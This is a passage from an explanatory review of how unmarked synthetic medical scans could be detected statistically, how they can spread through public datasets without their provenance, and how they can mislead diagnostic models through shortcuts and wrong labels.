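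accuracy = ½ Q(A) + ½ (1 − P(A)) = ½ + ½ (Q(A) − P(A))

The largest value of Q(A) − P(A) over all possible lists A is the total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no images in common. The best possible accuracy is therefore (1 + TV)/2.

Suppose images come in only three textures. Among real images, 50% are grainy, 30% are medium and 20% are smooth. Among synthetic images, the shares are 40%, 30% and 30%. The best detector flags the smooth images, catching 30% of the synthetic ones and wrongly flagging 20% of the real ones. The total variation distance (TV) is therefore 0.1, and accuracy is 55% on an equal mix of real and synthetic images. More computing power would not raise that accuracy.

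Synthetic images cannot be detected individually if the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of real and synthetic images is zero, or so close to zero that the best possible accuracy is barely above 50%. This is a property of the images and the generator, and a much stronger condition than current detectors being unable to spot them. Undetectable images can still do harm, for example if their labels are wrong.

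By the same formula, TV is at least the share of synthetic images that a detector catches minus the share of real images that it wrongly flags. Wang's radiologists caught 45.0% and wrongly flagged 7.6%, so TV for those X-rays was at least 0.37. For DSKI on the unfamiliar retinal photographs, it was at least 0.73. Neither set was close to undetectable. But this minimum reflects every difference between the synthetic and real images, including differences in where the real images came from.

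### Detecting a set when single images pass

Images that are almost undetectable one at a time can still be easy to detect in bulk. The Bhattacharyya overlap helps to show why. It is the sum, over all possible images, of the square root of the product of the image's probabilities under P and Q. The overlap is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with nothing in common. In the texture example, it is √(0.5 × 0.4) + √(0.3 × 0.3) + √(0.2 × 0.3), or about 0.99.

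The total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of real and synthetic images limits how accurately any detector can tell them apart. TV can never exceed √(1 − overlap²), where overlap is the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which equals 1 when the two distributions are identical. With an overlap of 0.99, TV is at most 0.141, so if real and synthetic images are equally common, no detector can classify a single image correctly more than about 57% of the time.

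Now suppose someone has to decide whether a set of 500 images is all real or all synthetic. If the images are independent, their probabilities multiply, so the overlap for the whole set is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.0066. The best test's error rate is at most half the overlap, here 0.33%, so it is right more than 99% of the time. The table gives the range for the best possible accuracy at different set sizes.

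| Images in the set | Overlap | Best accuracy is at least | Best accuracy is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 50.5% | 57.1% |
| 10 | 0.904 | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| 100 | 0.366 | 81.7% | 96.5% |
| 500 | 0.0066 | 99.7% | over 99.99% |

The extra accuracy comes from averaging, as a simple case shows. Suppose that breast area in mammograms follows a bell curve, and that a generator makes breasts too large by 0.28 of a standard deviation on average, which also gives an overlap of 0.99. The best cut-off on breast area is right only 55.6% of the time for a single mammogram. Averaging 500 mammograms reduces the random variation by a factor of about 22 but leaves the generator's error unchanged, so a cut-off on the average is right 99.9% of the time.

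### Tests on sets of real and synthetic scans

Mammogram generators can get the size and shape of the breast wrong. *Knowledge-based anomaly detection for identifying network-induced shape artifacts* (2025) compared two sets of synthetic mammograms with the patient images they imitated, and neither set matched the patients' distribution of breast area. Their Fréchet inception distances (FIDs), 22 and 43, were within the usual range for synthetic mammograms, even though some of the images had visibly wrong shapes.

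*MammoRGB* (2025) reports figures close to the theoretical example. It compared 500 synthetic mammograms from each of three versions of a generator with 2,500 real ones, measuring how much the breast outlines overlapped between the two standard views. The largest gap between the real and synthetic distributions, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, was between 0.077 and 0.100. A cut-off placed where the gap is 0.100 would classify single images with only 55% accuracy, but a gap that large between the full sets would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 comparisons. In a closely related paper, *Simultaneous Dual-View Mammogram Synthesis Using Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2026), a non-expert judged 94% of the synthetic pairs of views to be anatomically consistent.

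Researchers can make the same kind of comparison with other types of scan. In William & Mary's *making medical images make sense* (2025), a team trained a diffusion model on functional MRI scans of people tapping their fingers, then compared the real and generated scans with a statistical method that accounts for uncertainty across the whole brain at once.

*Joint synthesis of longitudinal MRI and enhanced prediction of neoadjuvant chemotherapy response* compared features of real breast MRI scans, taken early in chemotherapy, with features of synthetic versions and found no significant difference (p = 0.904). A test with more patients or different features might still find one.

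A tool that appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026 also works on sets of images. According to Healthcare in Europe's *Building trust in AI-generated health data* (2026), Yulia Gel of Virginia Tech and colleagues at three other universities built it to check whether synthetic data could replace patient data in trials of imaging devices. They tested it by comparing synthetic mammograms with real patient data at different radiation doses. It is meant for people who already know which set is synthetic and want to know whether it is similar enough to the real one. Curators could in principle use it to compare a suspicious batch with trusted scans, but the announcement gives no error rates for any use.

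The tool combines statistics with topology, the mathematics of shape. A common topological method lowers a brightness threshold step by step. As the threshold falls, bright islands appear and merge, and holes open and fill in. A persistence diagram records the brightness at which each feature appears and disappears, so an island that appears at 200 and merges into its surroundings at 120 becomes the point (200, 120).

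*Functional Summaries of Persistence Diagrams* (2018) describes how to turn these diagrams into curves, average them for each set of images, and test whether two sets come from the same population. One such test measures the gap between the two averages, then shuffles the images between the sets and measures it again, perhaps 1,000 times. If only three shuffles produce a gap as large as the original, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The test is reliable only if the images would be interchangeable when there is no difference between the sets. *A Two-Sample Test on Weighted Persistence Intensity Functions in Topological Data Analysis* (2026) points out that two sets can have the same average diagram without their images being interchangeable, and the test can then give false alarms.

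### What detecting a set requires

The 99% figure assumes that the tester knows both distributions exactly. In practice, curators have to estimate the distribution of real scans from a reference collection, and they may have no examples from the generator. Real collections also differ because hospitals have different scanners and patients. A batch from a new hospital could easily differ from the reference by more than a good generator's output does, so a significant difference is a reason to ask where the scans came from but doesn't prove that they are synthetic.

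The images must also be independent. Five hundred slices from ten patients provide much less evidence than 500 slices from 500 patients, because slices from one patient are alike.

The most serious obstacle is the dilution of synthetic images among real ones. If only 2% of the 500 mammograms in the breast-area example are synthetic, the shift in the average falls from 0.28 of a standard deviation to less than 0.006, and the best cut-off on the average is right only 52.5% of the time. The number of images needed grows with the inverse square of the synthetic share, so restoring the original accuracy would take 2,500 times as many images, or 1.25 million, which is more than all seven chest X-ray collections in Tayebi Arasteh's study combined.

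A generator would be easier to detect in a set of mostly real images if it added a watermark or occasionally made an error that could not appear in a real scan, since one such image would show that the generator had been used. For subtle errors, the best defense is to test each contributor's images as a separate batch before mixing them with the rest. A batch of 500 synthetic scans is far easier to detect than the same 500 scans spread through a collection of 25,000.

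## How unmarked synthetic scans could enter and spread through datasets

Curators can test each contributor's scans as a separate batch only if they know who contributed what, and with public medical data they often don't. Researchers download a dataset, crop or relabel the images, merge them with others and upload the result under a new name. A note that an image is synthetic can be lost at any of these steps. Audits have documented many similar losses for real images, but apparently nobody has documented one for synthetic scans. The audits therefore show only how a synthetic scan could end up unmarked.

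### Copies without their original description

Anyone can upload a dataset to Kaggle or Hugging Face, two sites for sharing models and data. In *Copycats*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues (2024) traced copies of the ISIC images, close-up photographs of moles and skin cancers that the organizers of a series of competitions released between 2016 and 2020. In May 2024, Kaggle hosted 640 datasets related to ISIC, totaling 2.35 TB, about 62 times the size of the 38 GB of originals on the ISIC website. Hugging Face hosted another 27 datasets.

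Some of these copies added something useful, such as lesion outlines. But several popular ones, with about 13,000 downloads, gave no source or license. The researchers also found 350 Kaggle datasets related to BraTS, a collection of brain tumor MRI scans, and 24 related to INbreast, a set of mammograms. One INbreast uploader described the copy as a backup.

A dataset's name can also misrepresent its contents. One Kaggle copy of PAD-UFES-20, another skin-lesion dataset, contained ISIC images. A dataset titled "ACDC lung" contained heart scans, probably because a heart MRI competition and a lung tissue competition share the abbreviation ACDC. Someone who balanced a dataset by adding generated images of a rare disease could upload it just as carelessly, and the next user would have no reason to suspect that some of the images were synthetic. *Copycats* reports no such case.

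Copies of a dataset often keep only the images and labels needed to train a model, and drop patient identifiers, hospital names and scanner details. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues examined ten widely used medical datasets and found that six clearly linked each image to a patient in the original release. Without that link, a user can't split the images by patient or check whether an image came from a patient.

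The researchers doubt that companies selling clinical AI rely solely on open datasets, since these companies can buy or license better-documented images. If they are right, the risk from careless copies falls mainly on academic models, though these sometimes reach patients too.

### Models built on data that nobody could trace

In December 2025 *Scientific Reports* published a model meant to detect strokes from pictures of people's faces. The uploader of one of its two Kaggle datasets claimed 1,024 images of "different patients." Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* (2026) reports that they included Sylvester Stallone as Rambo, George Clooney, Angelina Jolie and Daniel Craig, some more than once. Adrian Barnett, a statistician at Queensland University of Technology, and his doctoral student Alexander Gibson searched the web for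 the pictures. Many showed people with Bell's palsy, a facial nerve paralysis that makes one side of the face droop but is not a stroke.

Barnett told Kaggle the dataset was scientifically worthless, but Kaggle left it up. According to Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement*, he then matched four of the photographs to an old paper in a Canadian dental journal. The journal complained to Kaggle about copyright, and by July 2026 Kaggle had removed the dataset. *Scientific Reports* retracted the stroke paper on June 29. Its editors wrote that the dataset could no longer be verified at its source and came with no information about ethical oversight or whether the diagnoses had been confirmed. Removing the page didn't delete copies people had already downloaded, and at least two other papers published in 2026 used the dataset.

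These pictures were real photographs with wrong labels, and nobody has suggested that AI generated them. Anyone who scrolled through the folder could have seen that something was off, because it contained pictures of film stars. A folder of plausible synthetic scans would have no such obvious sign.

Barnett's group had already studied two other Kaggle datasets, one on stroke and one on diabetes, which contain tables of patient details instead of images. Gibson, White and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, compared the datasets' documentation with nine items from TRIPOD+AI, a reporting checklist for studies of prediction models. Neither dataset came with information on when, where, why or how the data were collected. Both contained thousands of duplicate patients and almost no missing values, which is unusual for real medical records.

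Gibson and colleagues found 125 published studies that had built prediction models on the two datasets, neither of which they could verify as authentic. Three of the models had evidence of clinical use, and a medical device patent cited one model. *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*, in The Medical Republic, reports that developers had built another 11 models into computer or phone tools, and that two of these, both stroke risk calculators, were still online. By July 2026, journals had retracted seven of the studies (QUT, 2026).

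Several of the papers did name a source for the stroke data, but the sources differed. Two mentioned clinics in Bangladesh, one the World Health Organization, one clinical volunteers and one the consulting firm McKinsey. Most of these accounts must be wrong. When a dataset's source is missing, later authors may supply one, so the gap isn't always visible.

Citations then made the data look respectable. When Gibson and Barnett questioned one paper, an author replied with a list of 25 other articles that had used the same dataset. In a July 2026 preprint, researchers defended their use of the stroke data by noting that more than 100 articles had used it, a figure they took from Barnett's critique. The models also appear in 86 review articles, where few readers will check the original data.

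*Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* used 1,000 records from a public repository to study how to predict inherited diseases from blood tests and other measurements. Its researchers state that they cannot tell whether the measurements came from real patients or from software, so they treat the records only as a benchmark for comparing methods.

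Real images can also have untraceable labels. Retraction Watch's *Two publishers investigating studies claiming to predict blood type from fingerprints* (2026) covers more than a dozen papers published since 2023. The fingerprint collections these papers seem to have used never recorded blood type, so it is unclear where the labels came from.

None of these cases involves AI-generated scans, but they test a safeguard that people might otherwise count on, which is that developers, peer reviewers and editors will refuse data without a known origin. For the stroke and diabetes tables, that safeguard failed at least 125 times.

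### Figures from journal articles

Researchers have taken training images from published papers for years. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when hospitals had shared few X-rays of the disease, one widely used dataset took its images from online papers, PDFs and case-sharing websites. It held about 650 images, some 450 of them labeled COVID-19, according to *On the Composition and Limitations of Publicly Available COVID-19 X-Ray Imaging Datasets* (Garcia Santa Cruz, Sölter and colleagues, 2020). Two other groups then worked with radiologists to add new labels to the same images and released them as separate datasets.

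Software now does this on a much larger scale. Its source is PubMed Central, the archive of biomedical papers that the US National Institutes of Health runs. One collection, PMC-OA-beta, contains 1,848,719 figures. Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, write that nearly every open vision-language model with biomedical training data has learned from it. (A vision-language model is one that handles both images and text.)

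Lozano, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *BIOMEDICA*, collected 24,076,288 pairs of images and captions from about six million articles. More than half of the images are plots and charts, and about 17%, or roughly four million, are microscope pictures or clinical images. The team plans to add new articles every year.

People can't look at 24 million images one by one, so Lozano and colleagues used software to sort them into 2,000 groups of similar-looking pictures. Experts viewed 30 images from each group and chose labels for the group, which the software copied to every image in it. The experts therefore saw about 60,000 images, or 0.25% of the collection. A synthetic chest X-ray would probably land in a group of chest X-rays and get the same label as its neighbors.

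Synthetic scans can enter a collection such as BIOMEDICA without any dishonesty. Papers about image generators print examples of their output, and the captions normally say that the images are synthetic. BIOMEDICA keeps each caption with its image, so a developer who reads or searches the captions can exclude these images. If someone later extracts only the chest X-rays and their labels for a diagnostic model, the synthetic images are no longer marked. Their number is probably small compared with four million, but they could matter for a rare disease with few real images.

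Fraud is harder to filter out, because a forger won't say in the caption that an image is synthetic. In *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether peer reviewers would notice AI-altered figures. They took 52 real figures from 16 published studies and asked ChatGPT Images 2.0, an OpenAI image generator, to change each one so that the experiment seemed to have a different result, for example by reversing the trend in a protein's level. This took 5 to 10 attempts per figure on average, and the team discarded the failures.

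Twenty-four researchers with PhDs, all active peer reviewers, then judged whether each of the 52 real and 52 altered images was real or altered. They were right 50.5% of the time, no better than guessing. They flagged 38.5% of the altered images and the same share of the real ones. Three commercial detectors had AUROCs ranging from 0.49 to 0.79.

The figures were western blots, which show bands of protein, and photographs of tumors grown under the skin of laboratory animals. Because they were not scans, the 50.5% is weak evidence of how well a radiologist reviewing a paper would do. Wang's radiologists, at least, flagged synthetic X-rays far more often than real ones. The study also included only successful forgeries. It does show that reviewers can't be relied on to keep altered figures out of the journals that supply PMC-OA-beta and BIOMEDICA.

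There is good evidence that AI has changed the text of these journals. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) analyzed 1,194,287 papers from PubMed Central, which also supplies the figures. No comparable measurement of the figures seems to exist.

### Hospital archives

Many large public X-ray collections come from a hospital's picture archive, the system that stores every scan and displays it to doctors. The ChestX-ray14 dataset, for example, contains about 120,000 images of 30,000 patients from the archive of the National Institutes of Health's hospital. A synthetic image in an archive could therefore reach a public dataset without anyone deliberately adding it.

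AI-processed scans, such as denoised CTs, are the one kind of synthetic content that belongs in these archives. An archive may store the processed version beside the original or instead of it. Researchers who request "all chest CTs from 2024" could receive a mix of original and processed scans, and they couldn't tell them apart unless the export included the notes that the software wrote into each file. How often this happens is unknown.

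Patients also bring scans from elsewhere, on a disc or through an online portal, and the hospital may import them into its archive. Because the hospital did not operate the scanner, it has to trust what the files contain. A patient could supply an unmarked synthetic scan to obtain drugs or an insurance payment, or an intruder could insert one into the archive directly. Both routes are plausible, but there seems to be no published case of such a scan later turning up in training data.

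The evidence is better for text than for images. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* cites US survey figures showing that 31.5% of hospitals had put generative AI into their clinical work by 2024 and another 24.7% planned to do so soon. These are shares of hospitals, not of records, and the main uses are drafting reports and summaries.

Generated text can still affect an image model whose labels come from radiology reports. The paper gives the example of a patient with a small pneumothorax whose AI-assisted reports repeatedly say "no acute findings." If a developer later turns those reports into labels, the model will learn from a real X-ray of a pneumothorax labeled as normal. The image is real, so this is not contamination as defined here, but it can happen without anyone forging a scan or carelessly uploading a synthetic one.

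### Synthetic collections merged with real ones

Researchers have also openly released large numbers of synthetic scans. The SynthCheX collection contains 75,649 generated chest X-rays, and the RoentGen team's set has over 565,000. The total of about 640,000 is more than three-quarters of the number of real X-rays (816,183) in the seven datasets that Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues used. Both sets identify their images as synthetic, so the images become a problem only if someone mixes them with real ones and loses that information.

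*Project Imaging-X* (Tang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 1,000 open medical image datasets from 2000 to 2025 and found most of them small and narrow, which gives researchers a strong reason to merge them. The paper proposes combining datasets that share a type of scan or a task, and offers an online tool that automates this. The first step is to translate each dataset's metadata into a common format. Any field marking images as synthetic would have to be carried over, and that is easy to overlook if most of the source datasets never had such a field.

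Some developers now also want to use general-purpose generators to make training data. *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?* (2026) found that models trained only on generated images could recognize pneumonia, kidney stones and detached retinas in real images. The raw generated images often had watermarks, odd framing or extra borders. A researcher who crops them to look like ordinary X-rays may cut off a visible watermark along with the border, without intending to deceive anyone.

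In *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence* (2026), Shahriyar, Sehili and colleagues tested what would happen if someone submitted synthetic X-rays to a dataset as real ones. Each image had to pass two automatic checks. MedGemma, a medical AI model from Google, judged whether the X-ray was clear enough to use, and then a classifier estimated whether it was synthetic. They had trained the classifier on 1,500 real X-rays from ChestX-ray14 and 1,500 synthetic ones from an older generator called Cheff, but not on any images from SynthCheX.

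To set the classifier's cut-off, the researchers compared each submitted image with 3,000 other real X-rays. They counted how many of these looked at least as suspicious, added one, and divided by 3,001. They flagged the image if the result was 0.05 or less, meaning that at most 149 of the real X-rays looked at least as suspicious. This rule should flag about 5% of real X-rays from the same source.

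The classifier flagged 4,677 of 5,000 SynthCheX images (93.5%) and 110 of 2,297 real X-rays (4.8%). The quality check stopped about half of the synthetic images the classifier missed, leaving 152 (3%) that passed both. At the same rate, about 2,300 images from the full SynthCheX release would pass both.

The researchers also had an AI model help the submitter by picking the 20 best-looking images from a pool of 1,000, without access to the two checks. This raised the number that passed the quality check from 8 to 17 out of 20. But the number that passed both checks stayed at one or two, about the same as when the submitter chose at random. With only 20 images per test, a small advantage could easily have gone unnoticed.

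The classifier did far worse on real X-rays from another source, a collection at Indiana University. At the same cut-off, it flagged 568 of 957 (59.4%) as synthetic. *CTForensics* lacked this kind of test. A curator would have to reset the cut-off for each hospital, using trusted scans. Saving the files as compressed JPEGs also lowered the AUROC on SynthCheX from 0.987 to 0.841.

Shahriyar and colleagues conclude that curators should ask for a record of the exam, regardless of how the image looks. Missing records also affected their own study, in which they could describe the Cheff images only as "Cheff-identified" because the archive they used no longer had the prompts, settings or exact version of the generator that produced them.

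### How copies spread from one collection to another

An image in one public dataset is likely to be copied into others. In *Dataset Collections*, Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues (2026) measured this for 3D scans by looking for duplicates among 564,885 CT, MRI and other volumes they gathered from 1,034 public datasets.

They converted each scan into a short code called a perceptual hash:

1. Shrink the scan to a grid of 16 by 16 by 16 blocks, or 4,096 in total.
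2. Find the median brightness of the blocks.
3. Write a 1 for each block brighter than the median and a 0 for each of the others.
4. Count the positions at which two scans' codes differ. If there are 100 or fewer, treat the scans as duplicates.

Small changes in brightness or file format barely affect this code, whereas an ordinary checksum changes completely if a single value in the file changes.

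The team found 56,051 duplicate pairs using the hashes and another 62,436 by adapting the method to particular datasets and tracing overlaps by hand, for a total of 118,487. There are more pairs than surplus scans, because four copies of one scan make six pairs but only three of the copies are surplus. The surplus is 40,635 scans, or 7.2% of the collection.

The true figures are higher. Kirchhoff and colleagues checked 5,000 pairs by eye and found that 989 of the 1,000 pairs flagged by the hash method were duplicates, but so were 974 of the 4,000 it had not flagged. Many of those 974 were different reconstructions of the same scan or images taken at different times after a contrast injection. Public datasets therefore already contain several versions of the same scan filed as separate images, and an AI-processed version could easily be among them.

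The researchers describe the spread as a reuse graph, in which each dataset is a point and an arrow from one to another means that the second took images from the first. One path runs from the Medical Segmentation Decathlon (MSD), a set of scans for teaching software to outline organs and tumors, to AbdomenCT-1K, and from there to CADS:

| Dataset | What it contains | Record of where the images came from |
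|---|---|---|
| MSD | Scans for several outlining tasks | Its own documentation |
| AbdomenCT-1K | About 1,000 CT scans from six datasets | Limited |
| CADS | About 22,000 CT scans from 42 datasets | File names only |

Suppose that one CT scan in MSD were synthetic and only MSD's documentation mentioned it. To learn this, a developer who downloaded CADS would have to work out from the file name that the scan came through AbdomenCT-1K, trace it from there to MSD, and read MSD's documentation. Few people would do that for 22,000 scans. If MSD's curators later deleted the scan, the copies in AbdomenCT-1K and CADS would remain.

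The same image can also enter a collection through more than one dataset. The liver scans in the LiTS dataset are also part of MSD, under a different name. AbdomenCT-1K and CT-ORG both include LiTS, and a larger collection, AbdomenAtlas 1.1, includes both of these datasets. Unless its builders remove duplicates, a synthetic scan in LiTS would appear in AbdomenAtlas twice and count twice in training. It could also end up in both the training and test data of someone who believed the two came from unrelated datasets.

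Such overlaps are common. Kirchhoff and colleagues counted 782 small brain-imaging datasets from one website as a single dataset, which left 253. Of these, 136 shared scans with at least one other. The largest connected group had 107 datasets. The researchers have published the hashes so that others can check their own scans. They have also published a metadata format for recording which datasets a collection draws on.

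If the makers of a synthetic collection published hashes of its images, curators could search for copies in their own data, even after the description identifying the images as synthetic had been lost. The hashes would not match new images from the same generator, or copies that had been rotated, flipped or cropped.

Looser matching produces false alarms. Xu and colleagues used neural networks to look for close matches between a public set of test images and PMC-OA-beta. One network flagged 19.8% of the test images and another flagged 4.2%. When the researchers examined the 20 images that met their strictest criteria, nearly all of the matches showed the same view of a different patient, and at most one was a possible copy. Scans of the same body part look so alike that a close match is weak evidence of copying.

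### Datasets that their dates protect

A hospital could not have stored an image from a generator that nobody had invented yet. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced GANs in 2014, and Ho and colleagues published their diffusion method in 2020. OpenAI and Google's convincing X-rays came years later. The age of a collection therefore limits what could be in it:

| Collection | Date | What the date rules out |
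|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | X-rays from 2011 to 2016 | Diffusion models, and in practice GANs |
| PadChest (Spain) | X-rays from 2009 to 2017 | Diffusion models, and in practice GANs |
| CheXpert | Released in early 2019 | Diffusion models |
| COVID-19 sets from papers and websites | Collected in 2020 | Current commercial generators, but not GANs |
| BIOMEDICA | Articles up to its release, with yearly additions | Nothing, for its newest articles |

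GANs existed in the last years covered by MIMIC-CXR and PadChest, but early versions made small, crude images, and hospitals had little reason to file one as a patient's X-ray. BIOMEDICA keeps each article's publication date, so users can create a safer subset by leaving out recent papers.

This protection applies only to the original release. A copy of MIMIC-CXR on Kaggle could contain other images, since uploaders can mislabel datasets, as with the heart scans titled "ACDC lung". An old X-ray that someone has sharpened or edited with a new tool may keep its old date. Hospitals often shift or delete dates when they remove identifying details from files, so users have to rely on the hospital's account of when it collected the scans. The safest course is to download the data from its original host and compare the files with the host's checksums, if it publishes any.

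Older datasets also have drawbacks. None of the X-rays in MIMIC-CXR or PadChest shows COVID-19, and scanners and patients have changed since 2017. Developers who need recent scans have to use data from years when good image generators existed, but they can still test on an older collection, which is very unlikely to contain synthetic images.

### The missing count

Nobody appears to have published a count or estimate of unmarked synthetic images in any real medical dataset. Shahriyar and colleagues put synthetic images into their own test, so their figure of 152 does not measure how many are already in public collections. Barnett's group plans to audit 100 Kaggle datasets, but to judge their quality and fitness for medical research.

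The lack of a count is not evidence that synthetic images are rare. Shahriyar's results show that they would be difficult to count with current detectors. If a curator ran Shahriyar's classifier on 10,000 real X-rays similar to those in ChestX-ray14, it would flag about 480. If 100 of the 10,000 were synthetic, it would flag about 570. But the 4.8% false-alarm rate comes from a test on 2,297 X-rays, and because of sampling error the true rate could be anywhere from 4.0% to 5.7%. A collection with no synthetic images could therefore produce between 400 and 570 flags, enough to hide 1% contamination. The error could be many times larger for X-rays from another hospital.

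Tracing images back to scanner records would work better. Suppose the hospital that supplied a dataset drew 300 images at random and found a matching exam in its scanners' logs for every one. If 1% of the dataset had no exam behind it, a sample of that size would miss every such image only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the hospital could be fairly confident that the share was below 1%. Ruling out a share of 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 images. Edited scans do have a real exam behind them, so to find those, staff would also have to compare each image with the one the scanner first saved. Nobody can run these checks on a re-uploaded copy that has lost its patient identifiers and its source.

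## How unmarked synthetic scans mislead a diagnostic model

A synthetic scan that nobody can detect might seem harmless because, if it looks exactly like a real scan, a diagnostic model should learn the same thing from it. On this view, contamination would do the least damage where curators are least likely to find it.

This argument holds only if the synthetic images and their labels, taken together, follow the same distribution as real images and their labels, and the images are independent of the test data. Some synthetic sets seem to come close to meeting these conditions. In *Synthetic bone marrow images augment real samples*, classifiers recognized leukemia in real patients about as well after synthetic images had replaced all the real training images, 10% at a time. But synthetic images can act as a shortcut, have the wrong labels, leave out some kinds of disease or patient, or copy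 patients who are in the test data.

### What the argument gets right

Let P be the distribution of real pairs of image and label, and Q the distribution of synthetic pairs. If E is the set of possible pairs that a diagnostic model gets wrong, its error rate is P(E) on real pairs and Q(E) on synthetic ones. These rates differ by at most the total variation distance (TV) between P and Q, which also limits the accuracy of any detector. If TV is 0.02 and the model is wrong on 10% of synthetic pairs, it is wrong on between 8% and 12% of real ones. *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* (2026) uses the same inequality to infer that TV is at least the difference between a classifier's error rates on real and generated images.

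A small synthetic share limits the damage further. If synthetic pairs make up a share s of the data, the model that does best on the mixture is at most 2 × s × TV worse on real patients than the best model of its type. With 2% contamination, that is at most four percentage points, even if the synthetic pairs have nothing in common with real ones (TV = 1). This limit assumes enough training data to find the model that does best on the mixture. It is also an average over all patients, so a model could miss every case of a disease that affects 4% of them and still be within the limit.

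The labels matter as much as the images. *On the Reliability of Generative Augmentation* (2026) derives a similar limit that depends on how closely a generator reproduces each class of images separately. Reader studies and detection software usually test the images alone. Suppose a generator made perfect X-rays, half of them showing pneumonia and half normal, and someone swapped the labels. A detector that saw only the images could do no better than guess, because they would follow the real distribution. But a model trained on them with the swapped labels would learn to give every patient the wrong diagnosis.

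"Undetectable" also often means only that radiologists can't spot a synthetic image, though a neural network may do so easily. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, used four recent generators to make 32,200 counterparts of real photographs of big cats and bears. Many looked photorealistic, yet a network could separate them from the real ones almost perfectly.

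The researchers then built a worst case by training a classifier on generated images with correct labels and real images with reversed labels. It was wrong on as few as 0.5% of the generated images and on 99.25% of the real ones, so a classifier can do well on synthetic images and still fail on real ones. The researchers stress that ordinary training would almost certainly never produce such a classifier. When they trained 90 ordinary networks on generated images alone, the networks that made more errors on generated images usually made more on real ones too.

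### Synthetic images as a shortcut

A diagnostic model may learn to recognize synthetic images, even though that isn't its task, if doing so helps it predict the labels. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) argues that if a model can read a non-disease feature from an image, and the feature correlates with the label, nothing discourages the model from using it. The paper applies this to both large pretrained models and small ones. A model could therefore use traces of a generator to predict labels, just as it can use chest tubes to predict pneumothorax in X-rays.

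Those traces can be very easy to detect. Shahriyar and colleagues tested a classifier that used only six simple statistics of an X-ray's pixels. It flagged 55.6% of the images from SynthCheX, a generator that was not in its training data, and only 2.2% of the real ones. Some of that difference may come from how the two collections processed their files, which would be a flaw in a detector. But a diagnostic model can use traces of file processing as a shortcut just as well as traces of the generator.

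Babu, Sathish and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Synthetic Simplicity* with ultrasound images of the heart. They trained a standard network to distinguish views showing two of the heart's chambers from views showing all four, using 400 images of each. A setting called α controlled how closely an image's source (real or synthetic) matched its label. It set both the share of two-chamber images that were real and the share of four-chamber images that were synthetic, so at α = 1 every two-chamber image was real and every four-chamber image was synthetic.

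The test set had 100 real and 100 synthetic images of each view. At α = 1, the network did well on real two-chamber images and synthetic four-chamber images, but its accuracy on real four-chamber images was close to zero, far below the 50% that guessing would give. It had learned to tell real images from synthetic ones instead of counting chambers. At α = 0, the pattern reversed. At α around 0.5, where both views had about the same mix of real and synthetic images, accuracy was steady and the effect disappeared.

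Accuracy fell more suddenly on the ultrasound images than in a parallel test with handwritten digits. Babu and colleagues suggest that harder tasks push a network toward the easier feature. But their digit network had a different design and 15 times as many training images per class (6,000), so difficulty may not be the only reason.

A class made up entirely of synthetic images is an extreme case. A more likely one is a dataset in which someone has used generated images to make up for a shortage of diseased patients. Suppose it has 900 real normal scans, 100 real diseased scans and 800 synthetic diseased scans, and a model learns the rule "synthetic means diseased":

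| Training images | Number | Answer under the rule | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, normal | 900 | Normal | 900 |
| Real, diseased | 100 | Normal | 0 |
| Synthetic, diseased | 800 | Diseased | 800 |
| Total | 1,800 | | 1,700 (94%) |

The rule is 94% accurate in training, but its sensitivity to real disease is zero. If the developer holds back a random fifth of the images for testing, the rule will score about 94% on those too. Only a test on real scans would reveal this failure.

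Training strongly favors this rule. A model that outputs a disease probability of 0.5 for every image has an average cross-entropy penalty of 0.69. A model that outputs nearly 1 for synthetic images and 0.1 for real ones, because a tenth of the real ones are diseased, has an average penalty of 0.18. The shortcut removes nearly three-quarters of the penalty before the model has learned anything about the disease.

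Further training may still improve the model, since the remaining penalty comes entirely from the real scans. It could then end up about as good as a model trained on the 1,000 real scans alone, but the developer would believe the model had learned from 900 diseased patients when it had learned from 100. Developers also often stop training when the score on held-out images levels off, and here that score would be high from the start.

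*Do Synthetic Brain MRIs Reliably Improve Tumour Classification?* (2026) notes that the risk of learning such source-specific signals grows with the synthetic share. The risk also depends on how the synthetic images are distributed across labels. If they make up the same share of each label, being synthetic doesn't predict the label, so there is no shortcut to learn. In the example, a developer could equalise the shares by removing the 800 synthetic scans, or by adding 7,200 synthetic normal ones, which would make both classes eight-ninths synthetic. A developer who doesn't know that the dataset contains synthetic scans can't do either.

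Carefully designed synthetic images can even weaken shortcuts. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *RoentMod*, built an editor that adds a chosen finding to a real chest X-ray. When they tested existing diagnostic models with the edited images, adding one finding changed the predictions for unrelated ones. Adding fluid in the lungs, for example, changed the predicted probability of a hernia. They then trained a new model on real X-rays and edited versions of them, which largely corrected the problem.

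The rule "edited means diseased" probably did not help the model much, because the model was learning six findings at once. An edited X-ray with a lung mass was a negative example for the other five, so knowing that an image was edited did not reveal which finding it showed. But because each edit added a single finding, the model learned a weaker false pattern and tended to underestimate the probability of a finding when another was present, as is often the case in sick patients.

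### Images that do not show what their label says

The label of a synthetic image often comes from the prompt used to generate it. If someone asks for an X-ray with a lung nodule and files the result under "nodule", the label is right only if the image shows one.

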